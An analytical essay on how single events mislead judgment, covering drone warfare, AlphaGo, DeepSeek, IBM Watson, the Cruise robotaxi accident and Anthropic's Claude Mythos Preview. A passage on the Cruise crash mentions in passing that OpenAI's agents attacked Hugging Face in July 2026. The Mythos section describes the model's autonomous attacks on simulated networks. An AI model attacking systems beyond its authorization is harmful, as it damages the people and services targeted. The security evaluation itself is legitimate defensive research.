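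The war on land is even weaker evidence about war at sea. Jajcay's team flew its drones from up to ten kilometres away, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Those who believe in massed cheap weapons would expect long-range drones and uncrewed boats to overwhelm a warship's defences by numbers. Under Biddle's approach, it would matter more which fleet finds the other first and how well its ships and aircraft work together. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that FPV drones suit a massed, static land war but not the way the American Marine Corps plans to fight, in scattered units with uncertain supplies.

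### What armed forces bought and cut

Russia followed Ukraine in creating a separate drone branch, according to Forces News (2026), and both countries have put more money and people into drones. In February 2024 the American army cancelled a new scout helicopter, and its chief of staff, Randy George, said the war in Ukraine had shown that aerial reconnaissance had fundamentally changed. This was a fairly careful lesson, because drones in Ukraine had been doing the scouting that the helicopter was meant to do. The Marine Corps gave up its tanks, but it announced that decision in March 2020, six months before the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, so neither war can have caused it.

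Sceptics and enthusiasts agree that ground forces need much better defences against drones, a conclusion Rubin, Hecht and Kofman all reached. These defences are worth buying whether drones have transformed war or only made it harder for unprepared forces, so an army need not settle that question first.

None of this is much evidence about artificial intelligence. Hecht notes that nobody used drone swarms in Nagorno-Karabakh. CNAS found in 2024 that people still piloted most drones in Ukraine and that few drones worked together in networks. Jajcay's drones had no compass or satellite navigation, and a navigator gave the pilot spoken directions. In August 2026, PetaPixel's *The FPV Drone Footage From Ukraine Is Unprecedented* still described pilots steering by radio or optical fibre. Jamming can break the link between pilot and drone, which gives both armies a strong reason to want software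 that can finish an attack without it, and Ukraine plans to use AI in its drone force. But the casualty figures combine all kinds of drones, so they cannot show how much such software has contributed.

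## Two "Sputnik moments" in AI: AlphaGo in 2016 and DeepSeek in 2025

The best-known demonstrations of AI have been games and software releases rather than battles. Commentators have compared two of them to Sputnik 1, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company, DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the defeat supposedly shocked China into writing a national AI plan. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company before it.

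Sputnik alarmed Americans, according to CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, because it revealed both that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. The launch was strong evidence that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach America, but poor evidence of how many it had. American analysts and politicians nevertheless came to fear a "missile gap". Some analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, after studying spy-satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. America was in fact ahead, but Kennedy enlarged its missile force anyway.

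Other responses to Sputnik, such as founding NASA and paying for science teaching, have a better reputation. So when people call an event a Sputnik moment, they may be right that it stirred a government to act, even if the government misread it.

### What a Go board could show

AlphaGo won 4–1. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search them all, and many experts had thought programs were another decade away from beating a top professional. AlphaGo learned first by imitating moves from human games and then by playing against itself. Its victory was strong evidence that neural networks could acquire something like the judgement that Go players call intuition.

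But Go suits computers unusually well. The rules are complete, both players see the whole board, and the final position settles who won. A program can therefore play millions of practice games and learn from a correct result each time. War has none of these features, yet Chinese military writers took AlphaGo's victory as a sign that AI could help to command armies, according to a 2017 survey of their work by the American analyst Elsa Kania.

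Five games could not show that such programs play Go soundly against every opponent. Lee won the fourth after playing a surprising move that AlphaGo misjudged. In 2023 an American amateur beat another leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a slow encirclement that a decent human player would have noticed.

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) inferred that AI might come to depend less on data, so that research could spread beyond a handful of big companies. That was reasonable for Go, where a program can use the rules to generate all the practice it needs, but it was a poor guide to the language models that came next, which learn from trillions of words of human text. Learning by trial and error returned in the 2020s, most successfully in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer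 much as it can score a game. Even board games can be hard without as much practice as AlphaGo Zero had. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI models struggled to learn a complex board game from experience.

### Did the match cause China's plan?

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Two weeks later, CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017) called AlphaGo a second Sputnik and a wake-up call for China. In December, Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) repeated the idea, crediting the New York Times.

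The people who tell this story disagree about which match it was. CFR says it was Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, while the investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose 2018 book *AI Superpowers* did much to spread the story, says it was the defeat of the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Ke Jie's defeat is very unlikely to have prompted the plan, because China's science minister had said in March 2017 that his ministry was already drafting it.

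The 2016 match came early enough, but Chinese planning for AI had begun before it:

- In July 2015 the State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines listed AI as one of eleven priorities.
- On March 16, 2016, the day after the match ended, China's legislature approved a five-year plan that named AI technologies. Officials had worked on it for far longer than a week.
- In May 2016 four government bodies issued a three-year action plan for AI, which carried out the 2015 guidelines.

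The Carnegie commentary describes 2017 as the year when countries across the world began to make AI central to their plans. Canada announced a national AI strategy that March, and the White House had published a research plan the previous October, though neither country had seen its own Go champion lose to a machine. Suppose the chance of a Chinese plan by the end of 2017 was 95% if the match mattered and 80% if it did not. The Bayes factor is then about 1.2, so the plan is very weak evidence that the match mattered.

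The size of the 2017 plan is better evidence. It aimed at a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, while the action plan of May 2016 had aimed at a market of around 100 billion yuan by 2018. Professors who advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that AlphaGo was a kind of Sputnik moment for officials. They were in a position to know, although AI professors also had reason to like a story that brought in money. South Korea's response shows that the match could at least affect budgets. Within days, its government announced about 1 trillion won for AI research over five years, and its president credited "the AlphaGo shock".

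But plenty else happened in China between the two plans. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a boom already under way, with AI conferences in the leading cities and investors busy meeting chatbot start-ups. According to Axios, the government also blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat, which would be a strange choice if it wanted to use a national humiliation to rally the public.

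The story has also been useful to the people who tell it. CFR told it while asking for a "surge of focus and funding" in the United States. Kai-Fu Lee, who also told it, invested in Chinese AI companies. In *This is China's Sputnik moment*, Meng (2023) draws on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in two Chinese cities to argue that international investors and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in much the same way. The match probably helped officials who already wanted an AI plan get a bigger one, and perhaps get it sooner, much as the war in Spain had helped Voroshilov.

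### The crash of January 27, 2025

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released a language model called V3, and on January 20, 2025 it released R1, a version that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on published tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, after DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's app store, investors sold technology shares and Nvidia fell by almost 17%. Nvidia's market value dropped by $593 billion according to *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, and by $589 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

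Investors reasoned that if a company could train such a model for less than $6 million, the industry would need far fewer chips. But DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier, with V3, and Nvidia's shares had not collapsed then. The main change by January 27 was that many more people were talking about it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from that week, Dario Amodei called V3 the real innovation and the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". Amodei runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek. He later told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the people who misread the event had not been following the field and had missed the earlier steps. This fits Jervis's point about evidence that arrives all at once.

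Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. They fell again in the spring, largely over tariffs, and did not pass their old level until June. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. The collapse in demand that sellers feared in January didn't come, but later news about demand for chips drove much of the rise, so it doesn't prove that they were foolish to sell.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

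The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost down by stage of training.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustment | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed hourly rent for one H800, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the total is an estimate of what the final run would have cost on rented chips. The report says the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

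Some people suspected DeepSeek of lying. Epoch AI, a research group, checked the figure against the model's design and the amount of text it was trained on, and found it entirely plausible. It estimated that the computing for R1 cost about a further $1 million. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000, which was misread in turn. ITPro ran the headline "DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending", although R1 could not have existed without V3.

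DeepSeek's other costs were much larger. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion, though High-Flyer also used them for trading. American companies have similar hidden costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that went to the final training of models it released. At the same ratio, DeepSeek's $5.6 million final run would imply about $56 million in total spending on research and development computing. The error in January was to compare the cost of DeepSeek's final run with other companies' entire budgets.

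DeepSeek still looks good in a fairer comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3, and performed no better. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, also about eleven times as many.

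### How far DeepSeek was on trend

Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained up to a year earlier, had cost "a few $10M's". He also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve its expected cost. On those assumptions, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

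Amodei was not neutral, and both the fourfold rate and the halving are his own guesses. He also cites his team's 2020 estimate of only 1.68-fold a year, which left out hardware improvements and which he considers out of date. The table shows V3's expected cost after a full year at each rate, with the same halving.

| If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost | Expected cost of V3 at 1.68-fold a year | Expected cost of V3 at 4-fold a year |
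|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $6.0 million | $2.5 million |
| $30 million | $8.9 million | $3.8 million |
| $50 million | $14.9 million | $6.3 million |

At the faster rate, DeepSeek's $5.6 million was roughly on trend or somewhat behind it. At the slower rate, it was ahead, but by less than a factor of three. The cost should have only mildly surprised anyone who knew the trend. The bigger surprise was that a Chinese company was the first to reach it, and Amodei agreed that this mattered.

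DeepSeek's price was further off trend than its training cost. R1 cost $2.20 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1, a 27-fold difference. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate a 27-fold drop takes about 15 months, but R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. At the time, Epoch AI attributed the gap to OpenAI charging a large markup and DeepSeek almost none. OpenAI responded on January 31 by releasing a small reasoning model, o3-mini, at $4.40, which supports this explanation.

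Roodman and Bye also find that prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Steep early drops are therefore normal, though they are not usually quite this steep. By the summer of 2026, a model could match the January 2025 model's score on a hard science test at 1/725 of the cost per question.

Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that they fall five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared posted prices across 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only roughly halved each year. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. A benchmark trend can show that R1's price was less unusual than it looked, but it doesn't measure how much customers saved.

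### What governments and companies did about it

Almost nobody in the industry acted as if computing power now mattered less. Within two weeks of the crash, Microsoft stood by its plan to spend about $80 billion in a year and Meta by its plan to spend at least $60 billion, mostly on data centres, while Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases. Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive and said that computing was more important than ever. Companies did copy smaller things. Users could read R1's reasoning, and OpenAI soon showed more of its own models' reasoning. In August 2025 OpenAI also released its first language models in years that anyone could download.

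President Trump described DeepSeek as a wake-up call, and several federal agencies and states banned its app from official devices. Trump had announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, six days before the crash, so it was not a response to it.

The main argument was over export controls, the American rules that since 2022 had kept the best AI chips out of China. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, others that they needed tightening. DeepSeek's success was weak evidence for either view. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first rules, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023. A talented Chinese company with thousands of legally bought chips might well have built V3 whether or not the later controls worked. DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are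 the problem", which suggests that the controls had not failed completely. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before the crash and thought them even more important afterwards, so the event did not change his mind about what to do.

The US government acted on both lessons in turn. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a weaker chip made for China. In July it said it would let sales resume, and in December it decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200. DeepSeek's release cannot have been the reason for all three decisions. Companies also used the alarm. In March 2025 OpenAI cited DeepSeek when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the general method in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

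### The lessons against the evidence of 2026

So far, the evidence contradicts the claim that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Amodei had predicted that companies would put any savings into better models, and his own company did. This spending doesn't prove that the companies are right to buy so much computing, but they have kept doing so for almost two years with DeepSeek's methods available to copy. The narrower lesson still holds that a follower that learns what works from the leaders can get close to them for a fraction of what they spent.

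The evidence on export controls is mixed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argued that controls cannot completely stop a country from building near-frontier models, and Chinese companies have kept building them. But the controls may still limit how much computing capacity China has. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Smuggling may also be limited. Amodei had argued that a billion dollars' worth of chips could be hidden, but doubted that ten billion could. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia, which is below the amount Amodei doubted could be hidden.

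The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek a Sputnik moment, and Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* read this as a fear that China had caught up with or even overtaken America. The best models with downloadable weights are now mostly Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between them is a rough test of whether China has caught up. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1, and Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the gap closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

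So the world noticed Chinese AI at about the time it was closest to the leading models, and anyone who extrapolated from there expected too much. Amodei had warned that reasoning models were at a "crossover point", where the new kind of training was still cheap and several companies could do it well. He expected this to end rapidly, but it has not quite ended, since a lag of four months is short.

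The pattern recurred on a smaller scale in the autumn of 2026. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on an independent index of capability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and three other leading American models scored 53. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November, and by December 4 Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Unlike R1, Kimi was not startlingly cheap. Its output cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5's and the same as that of one of OpenAI's models.

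## Companies that judged by one event: IBM after Jeopardy! and Cruise after a street accident

IBM misjudged a machine it had built itself, unlike most of the people who drew the wrong lessons from AlphaGo and DeepSeek. In February 2011 its computer Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the best players of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in front of about 15 million viewers. The next day, IBM said in an advertisement that it was already "exploring ways to apply Watson skills" to health care, finance, law and academia (quoted in Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*).

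### What the quiz tested

*Jeopardy!* clues are full of puns and indirect hints, and the first player to press a buzzer gets to respond. AI experts called Watson's win even more extraordinary than the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue computer over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday*. The win was good evidence of progress in language processing, which was the scientist David Ferrucci's goal when he proposed the project in 2006, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021).

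Each Jeopardy! clue has one short, undisputed answer, and IBM's researchers found that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Players can also stay silent when they are unsure, and Watson pressed the buzzer only when its confidence score was high enough. At the end of the first game, when every player had to respond, Watson answered Toronto to a clue in the category of American cities. Doctors can't skip the hard cases, which are the ones where they most want advice.

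IBM had reason to hope Watson could help in medicine, because doctors cannot read all the research in their field and Watson could search a huge amount of text in seconds. But a system that could only match clues to facts would have won the quiz about as easily as one that could also follow a patient's history, so the win was almost no evidence of which kind Watson was (the Bayes factor was close to 1). IBM could have learned more about Watson's readiness from Ferrucci than from the broadcast. According to Lohr, he warned colleagues to be careful what they promised, because they had built Watson for a trivia game and it might well fail a reading test for seven-year-olds.

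### Watson at MD Anderson

MD Anderson, a large University of Texas cancer hospital in Houston, began working with IBM in 2012. Their system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was supposed to analyse the records of patients with lung cancer and leukaemia so that doctors could "offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). IBM stopped supporting the system in September 2016, and the hospital put the project on hold indefinitely.

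By then MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017) reports that university auditors found the hospital had skirted procurement rules. Most of the agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC had not gone through competitive bidding, according to MacSurfer. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes the auditors as saying that the project never got approval through the usual IT channels. The auditors also said they were not judging the science or how well the system worked. The hospital had changed its patient record system in the meantime, and nobody had adapted the Advisor to the new one. The $62.1 million is therefore at least as much evidence of poor management as of flaws in the technology.

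A test by MD Anderson's own researchers is more informative about the machine. Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, reports that the Advisor extracted clear facts from patients' records, such as the diagnosis, with 90% to 96% accuracy, but was only 63% to 65% accurate on facts that depend on time, such as the order of a patient's treatments. A diagnosis is much like a *Jeopardy!* answer, because it is a single term that somebody has usually written down. A treatment history has to be pieced together from notes by different people, who abbreviate, contradict each other and leave things out. Watson failed at this second kind of task, which the quiz had not tested.

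IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. It recommended treatments, but only by following what human trainers had taught it about particular kinds of patient, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Mark Kris, who led the hospital's work on it, told IEEE Spectrum that what doctors take from a study may not be its main point (repeated in BigDATAwire, 2021). In his example, reported by Strickland, American regulators approved a drug in 2018 after a trial with 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Kris said doctors should now test every lung cancer patient for the gene the drug targets. Watson would not have changed its advice because of four patients. But a few cases can justify a large change when people understand the cause. The doctors were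 right to change their advice because they knew how the drug worked and it had also shrunk most of the other patients' tumours.

By 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to MM+M, and the health business made no profit on nearly $1 billion of revenue. In 2022 IBM sold most of that business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies to build it.

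Concluding that AI cannot work with patient records would also be an overgeneralization. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where one of OpenAI's language models checked clinicians' notes during some of the visits. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, though their patients did not clearly recover better. OpenAI helped to run the study.

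### The accident of October 2, 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), drew too narrow a lesson from an accident involving one of its cars. One night in San Francisco, a woman was crossing a street against the signal when a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car struck her 2.9 seconds later. The Nissan's driver fled.

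Cruise (2024) later published two investigations that it had commissioned. The engineering firm Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, but thought an attentive one would then have stopped to find out what had happened. The car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car and classed the crash as a side collision. The car was programmed to respond to a side collision by pulling over into the outermost lane rather than making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. It stopped because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, and its software never identified a person there.

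More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the meetings with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA. Cruise's staff meant to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but in three of the day's meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Journalists got a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. The DMV later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

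The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which carried out the other investigation, blamed managers' fixation on the news coverage. Early reports had wrongly said that the Cruise car caused the accident, and managers were determined to correct them. They were right that the Nissan had hit the pedestrian first, but regulators also needed to know that the Cruise car had then dragged her 20 feet. The firm criticized Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach", as Fortune (2024) reports, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead officials. That finding deserves some caution because the firm interviewed no regulators and, as Smith (2024) points out, its clients included GM as well as Cruise. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

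On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country.

### Crash rates as an alternative

One accident can't show whether a fleet of cars is more dangerous than human drivers. That comparison requires counts of crashes and miles driven, and among American robotaxi companies only Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, regularly publishes enough data on both. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in 2020. By the end of June 2026 their total had reached 271.3 million, including more than 50 million in the previous three months. Most AI accidents, such as the July 2026 attack on the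 model-sharing site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, have no equivalent of mileage that could be used to calculate an accident rate.

Robotaxi and human crash counts are hard to compare fairly because until 2025 robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes to NHTSA, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, a study for an insurer-funded institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They discarded about a quarter, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there had been no real crash. For each of the rest, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo instead focuses on more serious crashes, which people report more reliably. Both analyses compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and leave out motorways.

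| Study | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any that a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | With an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | With an airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
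| Waymo, 271 million miles | With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row means that Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo has an interest in the result, but it bases its counts on public reports, and the insurers' institute independently reached a similar conclusion.

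These figures have limits, though. Teoh and colleagues had to judge what a reasonable person would report. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so Waymo may be safer than the average driver without being safer than a careful one. Waymo has also driven too few miles for a precise estimate of its death rate. At the human rate in the insurers' study, human drivers would have only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

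Small samples can mislead even in a study like this. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on just two crashes. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been about half the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because they had no mileage for it. Cruise said it had driven more than five million miles by the time of the accident, which allows a very rough estimate. Teoh and colleagues counted at most 12 driverless Cruise crashes with injuries, or about 2.4 per million miles. That is nearly twice the human rate of 1.27 that they give for the San Francisco area. But Waymo's own benchmark for human drivers in the city, which is weighted toward the busy streets its cars use and adjusted for unreported crashes, is 6.71.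 Cruise looks worse than human drivers by the first figure and much better by the second, so the DMV could hardly have settled in October 2023 whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than people.

### Did regulators and General Motors overreact?

The accident was poor evidence of how often Cruise's cars hurt people, but engineers could trace what went wrong step by step to a specific defect. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct it with a software update. If the DMV had known only about the defect, an indefinite suspension would look excessive.

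The DMV had reasons to suspend Cruise beyond the accident itself. It had asked the company to halve its fleet after an earlier collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine, according to InsideEVs. San Francisco had also asked the state to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Most importantly, Cruise had withheld the worst part of its most serious accident. Regulators depend on companies to report their own crashes, so they had reason to doubt the rest of Cruise's record too, including the five million miles. The suspension was therefore reasonable whatever Cruise's true crash rate was.

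The DMV also kept its response narrow, letting Cruise go on testing with safety drivers and not suspending Waymo. In early 2026, a Waymo car braked from about 17 miles an hour to about 6 before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the child reported only minor injuries, according to The Verge Today. Waymo continued operating after federal investigators opened a case.

General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues write that two "infamous" crashes were enough to shut down robotaxi programmes: Cruise's accident and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. That claim seems too strong in Cruise's case. GM put another $850 million into the company in June 2024 and did not withdraw until 14 months after the accident. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on the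 business. In June 2023, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, was still predicting that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (Autoblog, 2023).

The accident and its concealment surely added to the costs, since Cruise lost its permit, many of its staff and about a year in which Waymo kept expanding. GM might have carried on for longer if neither had happened. It is hard to tell from outside how much they influenced GM's decision, and Smith notes that the Quinn Emanuel report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Waymo's record since then has shown that robotaxis can be safer than human drivers, but not that GM would ever have earned its money back.

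## Claude Mythos Preview: alarm in April 2026, doubt in May, attacks in autumn

Observers changed their minds twice in eight months about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can break into computers. They had no data comparable to Waymo's mileage to settle how dangerous it was. Officials treated it as urgent in April 2026, many security professionals thought by May that the alarm was excessive, and attacks using AI tools rose sharply in the autumn.

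Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws in a few weeks that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in a line of code in video software, though automated tests had run that line five million times.

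Anthropic expected other models to have such abilities soon, perhaps in the hands of people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. So it gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It called this programme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. The software developer Willison (2026) agreed with the decision the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*.

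Anthropic picked its own examples, as armies pick which strikes to publish, and it had an interest in impressing customers. But developers had already fixed the flaws it described in detail, so outsiders could check them. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a code computed from a text, which anyone can use later to confirm that the text has not changed.

### The bank meeting

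Also on April 7, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those they called in.

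The meeting was less dramatic than that headline suggested. Many of the bankers were already in Washington for their lobby group's meeting, as the White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Asking them to come to the Treasury took little effort, so it would have been sensible even if the officials thought a wave of attacks fairly unlikely. None of Anthropic's examples specifically concerned banks.

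The officials seem to have believed the warning. Anthropic was in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so the administration had no obvious reason to do it a favour. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell attended because the concern was about the financial system as a whole. Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out".

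The Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks three days later, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting. Several former senior American officials, including Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, contributed to a joint report published by three security organizations. According to CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos*, the report predicted that in the near term attackers with AI were "likely to overwhelm" organizations by exploiting flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

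### The AI Security Institute's tests

The best independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds of test. One uses short puzzles in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

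The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

Mythos succeeded only three times, but Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never finished in ten attempts each. If the three models had been equally good, the chance of all three successes going to Mythos would have been only about 3%. The average number of steps and the puzzle scores also point to a real improvement.

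The conditions were easy, though. The institute told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked the usual security software. The model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia's old air defences had similarly left it unclear whether drones would succeed against stronger defences.

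Mythos also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. That failure was weak evidence too, because the model got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so the test didn't show how well it could attack the industrial part.

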